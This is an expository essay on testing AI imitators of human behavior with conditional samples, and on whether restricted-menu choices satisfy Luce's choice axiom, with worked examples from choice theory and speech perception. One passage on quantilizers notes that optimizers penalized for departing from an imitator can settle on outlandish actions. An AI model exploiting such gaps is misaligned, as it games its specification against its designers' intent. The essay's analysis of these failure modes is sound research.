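# Do people's choices from a restricted menu match their unrestricted behavior, conditioned on that menu?

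## Conditional samples and the reason to restrict a person's options

An imitator is an AI system trained to produce the actions a person would produce, with the same probabilities. To check an imitator, a tester compares the person's probability distribution over actions with the system's, using examples of what each does. This takes a great many examples when the range of possible actions is large. Computer scientists have developed tests that need fewer examples by using conditional samples, which are draws from a distribution given that the outcome falls in a set the tester has picked. With a person, the natural substitute for such a draw is to allow only the options in the set and record which one the person takes. The tests work with this substitute only if the person chooses each option with the same probability as in their unrestricted choices that fall in the set. Psychologists and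 economists who study choice have long known of cases where these probabilities differ.

### Comparing two distributions through samples

Let D be the distribution of a person's unrestricted behavior in some situation, so that D(x) is the probability of action x, and let M be the distribution of the imitator's behavior in the same situation. Nobody knows either distribution, and the tester sees only samples. The number of possible actions, N, may be very large. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10^12 possible four-word messages and 10^60 possible twenty-word messages.

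Most current checks of imitators use a small N. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a collection of behavioral-science tasks for AI models, prompts a model repeatedly for individual answers and compares the pooled answers with the human response distribution. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) makes a similar comparison using economic games and finds large mismatches. Only one of twelve language models made ultimatum offers (proposals for splitting a sum with a player who may refuse) that matched the human average of 0.40 of the sum. In the prisoner's dilemma, no model cooperated at a rate within the human range of 0.20 to 0.50. Modest samples can reveal errors of that size, but not errors that are spread thinly over a huge set of actions or confined to rare ones.

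The usual measure of the gap between two distributions is the total variation distance,

d(D, M) = ½ Σ |D(x) − M(x)|,

where the sum runs over all actions. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that D and M give to any event, so it is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. An equivalence test with tolerance ε must accept with probability at least 2/3 when D = M, and reject with probability at least 2/3 when the distance is ε or more. In between, either verdict will do.

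Total variation distance gives little weight to rare actions, even though these sometimes matter most. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), ranks human-like actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, a bound that Carey (2019) writes as D(a)/q in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. If the human-like actions come from an imitator, its errors can grow by the same factor. At q = 0.01, a probability that is 0.001 too high can become 0.1 too high. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes a related weakness in optimizers that are penalized for departing from an imitator. They can settle on outlandish actions that the imitator did not confidently rule out. According to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), events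 that testers have almost no chance of observing will still occur with noticeable frequency once the public uses a model at scale.

*Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (Canonne, Ron and Servedio, 2015) lists the number of ordinary samples an equivalence test needs, which grows as the larger of N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √N/ε². Even recognizing a uniform distribution, which is easier, takes about √N samples. A uniform distribution over all N actions and one that is uniform over a hidden half of them produce samples that look exactly alike until some action turns up twice, and a repeat is unlikely with far fewer than √N samples. For the twenty-word messages, √N is 10^30.

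### Conditional samples and what they save

Canonne, Ron and Servedio got around this limit by giving the tester a stronger tool, as did, independently, Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Power of Conditional Samples in Distribution Testing*. The tool is a conditional-sampling oracle, an idealized source that takes a set S and returns a member of it. Write D(S) for the total probability of S. The oracle returns action x with probability

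D_S(x) = D(x)/D(S)

if x is in S, and never returns anything outside S. Each draw is independent of the earlier ones. Conditioning therefore throws away everything outside S and scales up the rest, and the odds between any two members of S stay as they were in D. If D(S) is zero the formula has no meaning, and the two groups patched the hole differently: in one version the oracle reports a failure, in the other it returns a member of S at random. The detail has a human counterpart, since people can usually pick something from a menu on which every option is one they would never have taken.

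A pair query draws a conditional sample from a set of two actions. Repeating the query lets us estimate how much more likely one action is than the other. Canonne and colleagues give a procedure that estimates this ratio to within a relative error η, with failure probability δ, using about K log(1/δ)/η² queries, provided neither action is more than K times as likely as the other. Lopsided pairs need more queries because the less likely action seldom appears.

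With conditional samples, testing whether D is uniform takes about 1/ε² queries, regardless of N. The tester draws a few actions from D and picks a few others uniformly at random from the whole list. If D is far from uniform, some pair will probably contain one action that is likelier than average and one that is less likely, and repeated queries restricted to that pair will show that the two are not equally likely.

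Many actions have parts, such as the words of a message or the fields of a form. For these, Bhattacharyya and Chakraborty (2018), in *Property Testing of Joint Distributions using Conditional Samples*, studied subcube queries: the tester names the allowed values for each part separately, and S contains every combination of them. Canonne, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Random Restrictions of High-Dimensional Distributions and Uniformity Testing with Subcube Conditioning*, use the simplest case, in which the tester fixes some parts and samples the rest, for example by fixing the first three words of a message and leaving the fourth open. They test whether a distribution over n-bit strings is uniform with about √n subcube queries, instead of about 2^(n/2) ordinary samples.

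Checking an imitator means testing whether two unknown distributions are equal. For this problem, Canonne, Ron and Servedio reduced the number of samples needed from a power of N to a power of log N. Adar, Fischer and Levi (2025), in *Optimal mass estimation in the conditional sampling model*, reduced the dependence on N to log log N, which Chakraborty, Chakraborty and Kumar (2023), in *Tight Lower Bound on Equivalence Testing in Conditional Sampling Model*, had shown to be about the least possible. The tester of Adar, Fischer and Levi chooses each set based on earlier answers. Kamath (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Equivalence Testing with Non-Adaptive Conditional Samples*, proved that a tester who must fix every set in advance needs about log N/ε² conditional samples, and that this many suffice. The table evaluates these formulas for ε = 0.1, using base-2 logarithms and omitting constants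 and minor logarithmic factors.

| Access to the two distributions | Growth of the cost | N = 10^12 | N = 10^60 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary samples | N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) or √N/ε², whichever is larger | 2 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^41 | Canonne and colleagues |
| Pair queries and ordinary samples | (log N)^6/ε^21 | 4 × 10^30 | 6 × 10^34 | Canonne and colleagues |
| Conditional samples, 2015 method | (log N)^5/ε^4 | 10^12 | 3 × 10^15 | Canonne and colleagues |
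| Conditional samples, sets fixed in advance | log N/ε² | 4 × 10^3 | 2 × 10^4 | Kamath |
| Conditional samples, sets chosen along the way | (log log N)/ε + 1/ε^5 | 10^5 | 10^5 | Adar and colleagues |

These figures show how the number of samples grows, but they can't be used to plan the size of a study. The method in the last row has constants so large that the paper presenting it includes an appendix on reducing them. At N = 10^12, both methods from 2015 need more samples than ordinary sampling, and they need fewer only when the set of actions is much larger. Only Kamath's result looks feasible in the number of samples it requires, and a tester who fixes every set beforehand could in principle print all the questions before the first participant arrives. But the sets in that method are random selections from the whole list of actions, and no participant could read a menu containing a random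 tenth of all four-word messages, which would have a hundred billion items.

That objection applies to the unrestricted oracle in general. Adar, Fischer and Levi (2024), in *Improved Bounds for High-Dimensional Equivalence and Product Testing using Subcube Queries*, call it "very powerful but not realistic", because anyone who can restrict a distribution to any set probably already has a full description of it. Their test needs only about n/ε² subcube queries for strings of n bits. Since n is the logarithm of N, a set of 10^12 actions needs about 4,000 queries, again ignoring constants. Pairs and subcubes are also the sets one could plausibly offer a person as a menu.

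### The cost of waiting for a rare set

Suppose a person has four possible actions, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09, 0.008 and 0.002, and S contains the last two. Then D(S) = 0.01, and D_S gives the third action probability 0.8 and the fourth 0.2. With 250 draws from D_S, the standard error of each estimated probability is √(0.8 × 0.2/250), or about 2.5 percentage points, so the estimate falls within 5 points of the true value about 95% of the time.

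An observer who can only watch has to wait for those 250 draws. The person takes one of the two actions once in a hundred occasions, so the observer needs about 25,000 occasions and discards all but 250. In general, waiting multiplies the number of observations needed by 1/D(S), so a set that comes up once in a million occasions requires 250 million observations for the same precision. If the experimenter could instead rule out the first two actions and ask the person to choose between the other two, 250 questions would be enough.

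An imitator might swap the probabilities of the two rare actions, giving them 0.002 and 0.008. Its total variation distance from the person is then 0.006, so it may pass a test with a tolerance of 1 percent, but the distance within S is 0.6. If the two rare actions rank highest in expected utility, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 draws from exactly this set. It takes the fourth action 20 percent of the time if it is built on the person's true probabilities, and 80 percent of the time if it is built on the imitator's.

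Sampling within S shows how often each action in S is chosen relative to the others, but not how often S itself comes up. A chain of conditional samples can often supply that probability, and *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples* (Adar, 2026) builds an algorithm on this idea. In the example, something other than the first action occurs with probability 0.1. Given that, one of the last two occurs with probability 0.1, and given that, the fourth occurs with probability 0.2. The fourth action's probability is the product, 0.002, and none of the factors is hard to estimate. The method fails when the chain has no steps of moderate probability. Canonne, Ron and Servedio describe a distribution in which one action has probability 1 − φ, with φ tiny, and all the others share φ equally. Sampling from any set that includes the common action returns it nearly every time, and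 finding the probability of one of the others takes on the order of 1/φ queries even with the full oracle.

The waiting is avoidable on the imitator's side. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare outputs by stopping a language model at intervals and shifting the sampling effort toward the partial outputs that seem most likely to end in the rare event. This works because one can copy a partial output and continue it many times. The same can't be done with a person halfway through a decision, so most of the work of checking an imitator is on the human side of the comparison.

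### Watching a person and asking one

Call what someone chooses when only the options in S are allowed a restricted choice, and write R_S for its distribution. A cheap test of an imitator would treat answers drawn from R_S as if they were draws from D_S. So everything turns on whether

R_S = D_S.

D_S and R_S come from different procedures. An observer gets D_S by leaving the person alone and afterwards keeping only the occasions on which the action fell in S, whereas an experimenter gets R_S by changing the situation before the person acts. Probability theory does not require the results to agree.

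The theory of conditional sampling takes the oracle as given, but its inventors offered examples of where one might be found. In one, Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues consider a lottery machine, which spins a set of numbered balls and lets one drop out. To check that the machine is fair, an inspector could run it with every ball inside, which would take a number of runs close to the square root of the number of balls. Or the inspector could load only some of the balls and treat each result as a conditional sample, and the number of runs needed would not grow with the number of balls. For this to work, they require that the chances of drawing the balls depend "only on the physical characteristics of every ball separately", so that removing some balls does not change the relative odds of the others. If two of the balls tended to stick together, or if crowding in the drum kept the lighter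 ones away from the exit, the inspector would be measuring the machine's R_S and mistaking it for D_S.

Their example of political polls doesn't need such a condition. Pollsters divide the population by some trait and sample each group separately. This is conditional sampling in the strict sense, because it restricts who answers but leaves each respondent free to give any answer. Canonne, Ron and Servedio come closer to a restricted choice when they suggest that a human expert might serve as a source of pair queries. But their expert judges which of two outcomes is more likely, and reporting that coffee is four times as likely as tea is different from choosing coffee four times in five.

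Psychologists have used people's restricted choices as conditional samples on a large scale. In Markov chain Monte Carlo with People, participants see two stimuli, such as two colors, and choose the one that better fits a word such as "lavender". The method treats each choice as a pair query and assumes that people choose x over y with probability π(x)/(π(x) + π(y)), where π is the distribution under study. Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, replaced the pair with a slider that moves one dimension of the stimulus while the others stay fixed, which makes each setting a kind of subcube query. They ran 25 experiments with 5,178 participants. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024) applies such methods to people and to the language model GPT-4. It states the assumption behind the slider as an equation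 between the probability of a choice and a conditional probability, and guarantees the right distribution only if the equation holds.

Harrison and colleagues derive that equation from a model of choice in which each option has a fixed utility plus random noise, and the participant takes the option with the highest total. The noise is independent across options and follows the extreme value distribution. As a check, a new group of participants rated how well the sampled colors fitted their words, and colors from the slider method scored well. These ratings are evidence that the method finds fitting colors, but weaker evidence that it gets the probabilities right, since a procedure could favor good colors and still get the odds between them wrong. In these experiments π describes a mental representation that no one can observe directly, so there is little to compare the choices with. Someone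 testing an imitator has more to compare, because D is ordinary behavior that anyone can record with enough patience. Luce's choice axiom states the condition that behavior must satisfy for the two distributions to agree.

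## Luce's choice axiom, the exact condition for equality

R. Duncan Luce, an American mathematical psychologist, proposed the choice axiom in 1957 and built his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior* on it. The axiom concerns one person who faces many different menus, where a menu is the set of options the person may choose from on one occasion. Write P(x, S) for the probability that the person chooses x from menu S, and P(B, S) for the probability that the choice from S falls somewhere in B. Luce's choice axiom is the rule that whenever a menu S is part of a larger menu T, and x is in S,

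P(x, T) = P(x, S) × P(S, T).

Luce's choice axiom requires the probability that a customer orders an espresso from a café's full drinks list to equal the probability that they order some kind of coffee from that list, multiplied by the probability that they would pick espresso from a list of only coffees.

Now let T be A, the full range of actions open to the person. Unrestricted behavior is a choice from A, so P(x, A) is D(x) and P(S, A) is D(S), while P(x, S) is the restricted choice R_S(x). The axiom becomes D(x) = R_S(x) × D(S). If D(S) is above zero, dividing by it gives

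R_S(x) = D(x)/D(S) = D_S(x).

The derivation also works in reverse, so for any menu S with D(S) > 0, R_S = D_S holds exactly when the axiom holds between A and S. Under the axiom, the person whose four actions have probabilities 0.90, 0.09, 0.008 and 0.002 would choose the third action 80 percent of the time from a menu of the last two.

A test of an imitator needs the equation to hold only for the menus it uses, such as pairs or subcubes. If the equation holds for every menu, and every action has some chance of occurring, the axiom also holds between any two menus. Then P(x, S) = D(x)/D(S) and P(S, T) = D(S)/D(T), so their product is D(x)/D(T), which equals P(x, T).

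Luce noticed that his axiom had the same form as a rule in the mathematician Alfréd Rényi's 1955 reformulation of probability theory. The usual theory starts with one distribution and derives the conditional ones from it by division. Rényi started instead with a family of distributions, one for each condition, linked by a chain rule. If C lies within B and B within A, the probability of C given A is the probability of C given B times the probability of B given A. Replacing the conditions with menus gives the choice axiom. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) includes a proof that a person satisfies the axiom exactly when their choices on all menus obey this chain rule. Anyone who treats restricted choices as conditional samples is therefore assuming the axiom.

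### The odds between two options

The axiom has an equivalent form that is easier to compare with data. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, is the rule that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available:

P(x, S)/P(y, S) = P(x, T)/P(y, T)

for any two menus S and T that both contain x and y. Assume for now that every option on a menu has a positive probability.

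To derive IIA from the axiom, suppose that S is part of T. Then P(x, T) = P(x, S) × P(S, T), and likewise P(y, T) = P(y, S) × P(S, T). Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(S, T), so the odds of x against y are the same on both menus. If neither menu contains the other, the odds on each match the odds on the menu that combines the two, so they match each other.

The axiom follows from IIA. If S is inside T, clearing the fractions in IIA gives P(x, S) × P(y, T) = P(x, T) × P(y, S) for every y in S. Since the probabilities P(y, S) sum to 1 over the menu S, adding these equations over all y in S gives P(x, S) × P(S, T) = P(x, T), which is the axiom.

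The axiom rules out menu effects, which are changes in the odds between two options that come from adding or removing others. The size of a menu effect is the change in the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds shift and measured in nats. A shift of 0.41 nats takes even odds to 60:40.

Both forms lead to a simple formula. Let v(x) = D(x) for every action. By the axiom,

P(x, S) = v(x) / Σ v(y),

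where the sum runs over the options y in S. Conversely, any set of positive numbers v produces choices that satisfy IIA, because the odds between x and y are v(x)/v(y) on every menu. If nobody has observed choices from the full range, one can fix a reference option z and let v(x) be the odds of x against z on the menu that contains only those two. The numbers come out the same up to a common factor, which the formula cancels. Luce proved the equivalence of the axiom, IIA and the formula for a finite set of options, and Rodrigues-Neto, Ryan and Taylor (2025), in *A stricter canon*, note that it holds for infinite sets too.

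The formula is very restrictive. A person with 1,000 possible actions could face about 10^301 different menus, but under the formula 999 numbers determine the choice probabilities on all of them.

Choices from pairs alone cannot confirm that these numbers are the probabilities of ordinary behavior. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2025), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus*, note that the axiom has no content when the data consist only of pairs, since no pair contains another. Luce used a product rule for pairs, which Alós-Ferrer and Mihm extend to any collection of menus. Under this rule, someone who takes tea twice as often as coffee on one menu, and coffee three times as often as water on a second, must take tea six times as often as water on any third menu that offers both. But suppose a person's odds are squared whenever the menu shrinks to two, so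 that an action four times as likely as another in daily life wins the pair 16 to 1. The pairs would still satisfy the product rule, with v equal to D squared, but a tester who inferred everyday odds from them would be wrong about every pair with unequal odds. The tester could discover the error only through a comparison that includes unrestricted behavior.

### Random utility and the race between options

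With v(x) written as e^α(x), the formula becomes

P(x, S) = e^α(x) / Σ e^α(y),

which machine-learning researchers call the softmax function and economists the multinomial logit. Horan, in *Extended Luce Rules*, describes Luce's model as the theoretical foundation of the logit. The difference α(x) − α(y) is the log-odds between x and y, on every menu.

Economists usually derive this formula from a random utility model, in which people choose the option with the highest utility, and utilities vary at random across people or occasions. The utility of option x is α(x) + ε(x), where the noise terms ε are independent and follow the Gumbel (type I extreme value) distribution, so the probability that ε is at most t is exp(−e^(−t)). Harrison and colleagues based their slider experiments on the same model.

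The derivation turns utilities into waiting times. Let W(x) = e^(−U(x)), where U(x) is the utility of x on this occasion, so the option with the highest utility has the smallest W. If U(x) has a Gumbel distribution, the probability that W(x) exceeds w is e^(−v(x)w). This is also the distribution of the waiting time for an alarm that rings at a constant rate v(x), so we can treat each option on the menu as an alarm and the chosen option as the first to ring. For x to be chosen at time w, its alarm must ring then while all the others are still silent. The density of this event is v(x) × e^(−w Σ v(y)), where the sum is over the whole menu. Integrating over all w gives the probability of choosing x, which is v(x)/Σ v(y).

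The race also shows why R_S and D_S agree here. Both are distributions of the first alarm in S to ring, but R_S covers every occasion, while D_S covers only those when no alarm outside S rings sooner. D_S therefore favors occasions when something in S rings early. If the alarms ring at constant rates, the time of the first ring in S is independent of which alarm rang, so keeping only the early rings does not change the proportions. Most other noise distributions lack this property. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, the Gumbel is the only distribution that yields the axiom when menus of three are included, though others also yield it for pairs alone.

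### What weaker theories leave open

The race makes every Luce rule a random utility model, but not every random utility model is a Luce rule. Suppose a person prefers a over b over c on half of all occasions, b over c over a on a quarter, and c over b over a on the remaining quarter. Offered all three, the person takes a half the time and b and c a quarter of the time each, so the odds between b and c are even. Without a, the person also takes b on the occasions when they would have taken a, so b wins 75 percent of the time and the log odds between b and c shift by 1.1 nats. This happens even though the person always takes the available option they most prefer at that moment. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the best-known counterexample of this kind, using options that resemble each other.

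In any random utility model without ties, restricted choices come from two kinds of occasions. On a fraction D(S) of them the person would have chosen something in S anyway, and the restriction changes nothing. On the rest the person would have gone outside S and must fall back on the best option inside it. Let Q_S be the distribution of these fallback choices. Then

R_S(x) = D(S) × D_S(x) + (1 − D(S)) × Q_S(x).

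The axiom requires Q_S = D_S, at least when D(S) is below 1. Random utility alone allows the two to differ widely. If a person's unrestricted choice falls in S once in a hundred occasions and D_S gives an action probability 0.8, the person might choose that action from the restricted menu with any probability from 0.008 to 0.998. Restricting the menu saves a tester the most observations when S is this rare or rarer, but at least 99 percent of the restricted choices then come from occasions on which the person would otherwise have chosen an action outside S.

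A still weaker condition is regularity, the rule that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. Random utility implies regularity because whenever x is the best option on the larger menu, it is also the best on the smaller one, so people choose it from the smaller menu at least as often.

Regularity does not imply random utility, as an example with four options shows. Suppose a person chooses among a, b, c and d with equal probabilities on every menu, except that on {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} option a has probability 0.45 and the other two have 0.275 each. Adding an option never raises the probability of another, so regularity holds. In a random utility model, a would be the best option in {a, b, c} on 45 percent of occasions, the best in {a, b, d} on 45 percent, and the best in both on 25 percent, since it would then be the best of all four. It would therefore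 be the best in at least one of these menus on 65 percent of occasions (45 + 45 − 25). On all of those occasions a would rank above b, which contradicts the person choosing a from {a, b} only half the time.

Luce's axiom implies that some random utility model fits people's choices, which in turn implies regularity, but the reverse implications don't hold. Evidence for regularity or for a random utility model therefore does not prove that R_S = D_S. A violation of regularity, such as experimenters have produced with decoy options, refutes both the axiom and random utility.

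### Options that people never choose

Suppose a commuter always walks to work. For the menu S of bus and taxi, D(S) is zero, so D_S is undefined. The axiom between A and S becomes 0 = R_S(x) × 0, which is true whatever the commuter does. If a flood closes the footpath, the commuter will take the bus or the taxi, but we can't predict which from a record of ordinary mornings.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues showed that, when probabilities may be zero, the axiom holds exactly when the options fall into ranked tiers and the person chooses from any menu only among the options in the highest tier present, following Luce's formula. For the commuter, walking would be alone in the top tier, with bus and taxi below it. The selection of the top tier satisfies a condition that the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed for rational choice without randomness: if some of the options that a person might choose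 from a large menu are also on a smaller menu drawn from it, those are exactly the options the person might choose from the smaller one. Luce had suggested such a link in his 1977 review *The choice axiom after twenty years*. In a passage that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues quote, he wrote that the axiom's greatest strength was its use "as a canon of probabilistic rationality". He was defending the axiom as a standard for choice, which leaves open whether people meet it.

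The tiers also describe the version of the conditional-sampling oracle that returns a random member of S when D(S) is zero. This oracle has two tiers, with equal weights in the lower one. A person's lower-tier weights may be unequal, and only restricted choices can reveal them.

A menu that mixes options the person sometimes takes with options they never take creates a harder problem. *General Luce Model* (Echenique and Saito, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who likes wine better than beer and beer better than soda. She sometimes chooses beer over wine and sometimes chooses soda over beer, but she never chooses soda when wine is available. Luce's formula cannot describe her. Because she never chooses soda over wine, soda's v would have to be zero, and then she would never choose it over beer either. The tiers do not help, because beer would have to share a tier with both wine and soda,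 while wine and soda would have to be in different tiers.

Echenique and Saito's general Luce model adds a first step. A function c picks out part of each menu, and the person applies Luce's formula to that part only:

P(x, S) = u(x) / Σ u(y) for x in c(S), and 0 for the rest of S,

with the sum running over c(S) and u(x) positive for every option. The most general version allows c to be anything. In the two-stage version, c(S) leaves out every option that another option on the menu dominates. In the threshold version, x dominates y when u(x) is more than (1 + α) times u(y), where α is now a fixed number that sets the threshold. Give wine, beer and soda the utilities 9, 3 and 1, and let the threshold be a ratio of 5. Wine dominates soda, at 9 to 1, but the ratio within each of the other pairs is only 3. From the full menu Alice takes wine 75 percent of the time, beer 25 percent, and soda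 never. From beer and soda alone, she takes soda 25 percent of the time.

This corrects the description of Alice, but the equation that a tester needs no longer holds. When S contains beer and soda, D_S gives beer probability 1, while R_S gives it 0.75. An imitator that copied Alice's ordinary behavior perfectly would never produce soda, and a tester who treated her restricted choices as conditional samples would penalize it for this.

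Echenique and Saito note that the two-stage model can violate regularity. Alice's utilities give an example. Suppose the menu has beer and twenty kinds of soda, each soda with utility 1. She chooses beer with probability 3/23, or 13 percent. Adding wine makes all twenty sodas drop out, which raises the probability of beer to 3/12, or 25 percent.

According to Horan, much of the recent work on zero probabilities overlooks the solution Luce proposed in his 1959 book. In that version of the axiom, the multiplication rule applies only to menus where no option always loses to another in a pairwise choice. On other menus, deleting an option that always loses such a choice doesn't affect the choice among the rest. Alice satisfies this version. But she violates the simpler 1957 axiom, which Luce returned to in his 1977 review and which is equivalent to R_S = D_S.

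Horan also gives a second interpretation, that the zeros reflect a small sample. An action with probability 0.002 has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 500 observations. In that case D_S exists but the record is too short to show it, whereas Alice would never choose a soda however long we observed her. Someone testing an imitator of long messages will seldom know which case applies, since almost every possible message has a count of zero in any record of practical size.

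### Speech sounds and the constant-ratio rule

Research on speech communication offers a direct test of the axiom. A listener hears a syllable in noise and picks an answer from a fixed list. The results go in a confusion table, with a row for each syllable spoken and a column for each answer. In a second session, the speakers use only some of the syllables, and the listener may give only those as answers. In 1957 F. R. Clarke proposed the constant-ratio rule, which says that the ratio between two entries in the same row stays the same when the table shrinks. Suppose listeners who hear "pa" answer "pa" 48 percent of the time, "ta" 24 percent, "ka" 8 percent and something else 20 percent. With only those three answers allowed, the rule predicts 60, 30 and 10 percent. The large table supplies D_S, the small one supplies R_S, and the rule is IIA applied to each row.

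Suppose the entries in the small table differ from the predicted ones by four percentage points on average. For common answers, that is close agreement, since a probability of 0.54 where the rule predicts 0.50 is a shift of 0.16 nats in log-odds. For rare answers, the same deviation could be serious, since 0.06 instead of 0.02 is a shift of 1.1 nats. An average over the whole table does not show whether the deviations are in common or rare answers.

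*Closed-set effects in consonant confusion patterns* (1989) describes a test of this kind with fourteen consonants, each following the vowel "a". Young adults with normal hearing listened to recordings of one male and one female talker at three levels of intensity and chose from answer sets of different sizes. For voiceless stops (sounds like p, t and k) and voiced fricatives (such as v and z), the pattern of errors depended on the answer set. For voiced stops and voiceless fricatives, the number of answers had no significant effect, though this doesn't show that the ratios stayed constant. Checking the axiom on a few menus may therefore not show whether it holds for the rest, because the same kind of listener doing the same task departed from it for some sounds and not detectably for others.

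Some results that look like failures of the axiom are evidence against a different assumption. In *On the Validity of Luce's Similarity Choice Model for Confusion Data*, De Soete (1984) examined ten published confusion tables and found that the similarity choice model does not fit all of them. That model adds to the axiom an assumption of symmetry, roughly that "pa" resembles "ta" as much as "ta" resembles "pa", and the data violated a form of this symmetry. Testing the constant-ratio rule itself requires data from two answer sets, because Luce's formula will fit any one row of a single table exactly.

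The axiom might be expected to hold more closely when people identify sounds than when they choose what they like, because the possible answers are rival explanations of one signal and only one of them is true. By Bayes' rule, learning that the sound must be one of four eliminates the other sounds but leaves the odds among the four unchanged. If the listener gives each answer with the probability it has given the signal, the choice on each trial satisfies the axiom. Even then, the axiom may fail when choices are averaged over trials with clear and faint signals. The argument also doesn't apply to a listener who always gives the most probable answer.

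Preferences work differently, because taking wine off the menu gives Alice no evidence about whether she wants beer or soda. She has to find a substitute, and the best one depends on why she wanted wine.

The axiom may not hold when people sort objects into categories, even though this task, like identifying a sound, has correct answers. Many theories of learning and memory use Luce's formula, also called the ratio rule, to turn the strength of each category in a person's mind into a probability of choosing it. In *Tests of the ratio rule in categorization*, Wills, Reimers and colleagues tested the rule in two experiments with artificial patterns made from twelve symbols on a grid. Under the assumptions of their analysis, the rule failed in both experiments.

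## Similar options

People who cannot have their first choice often take the option most like it. Luce's choice axiom instead divides the missing option's probability among all the others in proportion to how often people already choose them. So restricted choices can differ from conditional samples when some options resemble each other more than they resemble the rest.

### The red bus and the blue bus

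Debreu made this objection in 1960, using two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony and one of a Debussy suite. Economists now usually illustrate it with buses. A traveler drives to work half the time and otherwise takes a bus, and doesn't care whether the bus is red or blue. Unrestricted behavior D therefore gives the car probability 0.5 and each bus 0.25.

Let S contain the car and the red bus. Then D(S) = 0.75, and D_S gives the car 2/3 and the red bus 1/3. But if the blue buses stop running, the traveler will still drive half the time and take a red bus the other half, so R_S gives each option 1/2. The odds of car against red bus fall from 2:1 to even, a log-odds shift of 0.69 nats. The difference comes from the quarter of days on which the traveler would have taken a blue bus. Under the axiom, the traveler would drive on two thirds of those days, but they actually take a red bus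 on all of them.

The traveler's preferences are perfectly consistent. Each morning they prefer either driving or riding, and a new bus color doesn't alter that.

Similarity can even reverse which of two options is chosen more often. Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, describe Debreu's original example. Suppose a listener choosing between a Debussy recording and a Beethoven recording picks the Beethoven 52 percent of the time. When a second, equally good Beethoven recording is added, the listener picks each Beethoven 26 percent of the time and the Debussy 48 percent. The Debussy is then the most frequent choice from the full range, but it would lose a pair query against either Beethoven. Kohli and Jedidi cite five experimental studies, published between 1958 and 1969, in which which of two options was chosen more often depended on what else was available.

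### Elimination by aspects

In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a theory of choice, elimination by aspects, that accounts for such cases. An aspect is a feature that an option either has or lacks, such as being a bus or costing less than some limit. Each aspect has a positive weight, which reflects its importance to the person. The choice then proceeds as follows:

1. List the aspects that at least one of the remaining options has, but not all of them.
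2. Pick one of these aspects at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Eliminate every option that lacks it.
4. If one option is left, choose it. Otherwise go back to step 1.

For the traveler, let "car" and "bus" have weight 1 each, and let "red" and "blue" have weight 0.1 each, so that color matters slightly. On the full menu the weights add up to 2.2, so the traveler picks "car" first and drives with probability 1/2.2, or 45.5 percent. The traveler is equally likely to pick "bus" first, which eliminates the car, and then chooses between the colors evenly. The remaining 9 percent of the time, the traveler picks a color first and takes the bus of that color. The car therefore gets 45.5 percent and each bus 27.3 percent, so a conditional sample from the car and the red bus would be the car 62.5 percent of the time.

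When we rerun the procedure without the blue bus, the weights add up to 2.1, of which "car" has 1, so the traveler drives 47.6 percent of the time. The log-odds shift is 0.61 nats. As the weights of the two colors shrink toward zero, the probabilities approach those of the original example and the shift approaches 0.69.

If no two options share an aspect, a single round settles the choice and the procedure reduces to Luce's formula. In the random utility model behind that formula, each option has its own independent extreme value noise. Kohli and Jedidi show that the model becomes elimination by aspects if this noise attaches to the aspects instead and the person goes through them from highest utility to lowest. Two buses then share most of their noise, so both do well when "bus" ranks high.

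Nobody can plausibly weigh every feature of every option at once in a complicated choice, such as buying a house. According to Exploring Economics' *The quirks of human decisions*, psychologists have long modeled people as simplifying such choices by eliminating options, comparing them on one attribute at a time.

*Multialternative Decision by Sampling* (Noguchi and Stewart, 2018) reports eye-tracking data from choices among three options, two of them similar. People's gaze moved most often between the similar two. In the paper's model, people compare two options at a time on one attribute, and an option gains a point for each comparison it wins. An option with a 10 percent advantage wins half the time, and one with a 20 percent advantage almost always wins. The two similar options therefore seldom score against each other, while the third can score against both on whichever attribute favors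 it. Eye movements don't establish what the choice probabilities will be. But if options gain support only by comparison with others on the menu, removing one may also change the choices of people who would not have taken it.

### Nested logit

Economists often handle similarity with the nested logit, which sorts the options into groups called nests. Each option x has a positive weight w(x), and each nest k has a number λ_k, above 0 and at most 1, that is lower when its members are more alike. Let W_k(S) be the sum of the weights of those members of nest k that are on menu S. For an option x in nest k,

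P(x, S) = [W_k(S)^λ_k / Σ W_j(S)^λ_j] × [w(x) / W_k(S)],

where the sum runs over all the nests j with members on the menu. The first factor is the probability that the choice falls in nest k, and the second is the probability of x given that it does. If every λ is 1, the formula becomes Luce's. In terms of random utility, the noise of two options in the same nest has a correlation of 1 − λ², and options in different nests have independent noise.

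If the traveler's two buses are in one nest, the car is in another, and all three options have a weight of 1, the odds of taking a bus rather than the car are 2^λ to 1 with both buses running and 1 to 1 with only one. The second bus doubles the odds at λ = 1, and its effect disappears as λ approaches 0. With λ at about 0.13, removing the blue bus shifts the log-odds of car against red bus by about 0.6 nats, as it did under elimination by aspects when each color had a weight of 0.1. Kohli and Jedidi mention a proof by Batley and Daly that the parameters of the two models correspond one to one in a special case with three options.

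Under this formula, two options in the same nest have odds of w(x)/w(y) on every menu that contains both, because the other factors cancel. So if S lies inside one nest, R_S = D_S exactly. For example, choices from a menu of only buses are true conditional samples, however similar the buses are.

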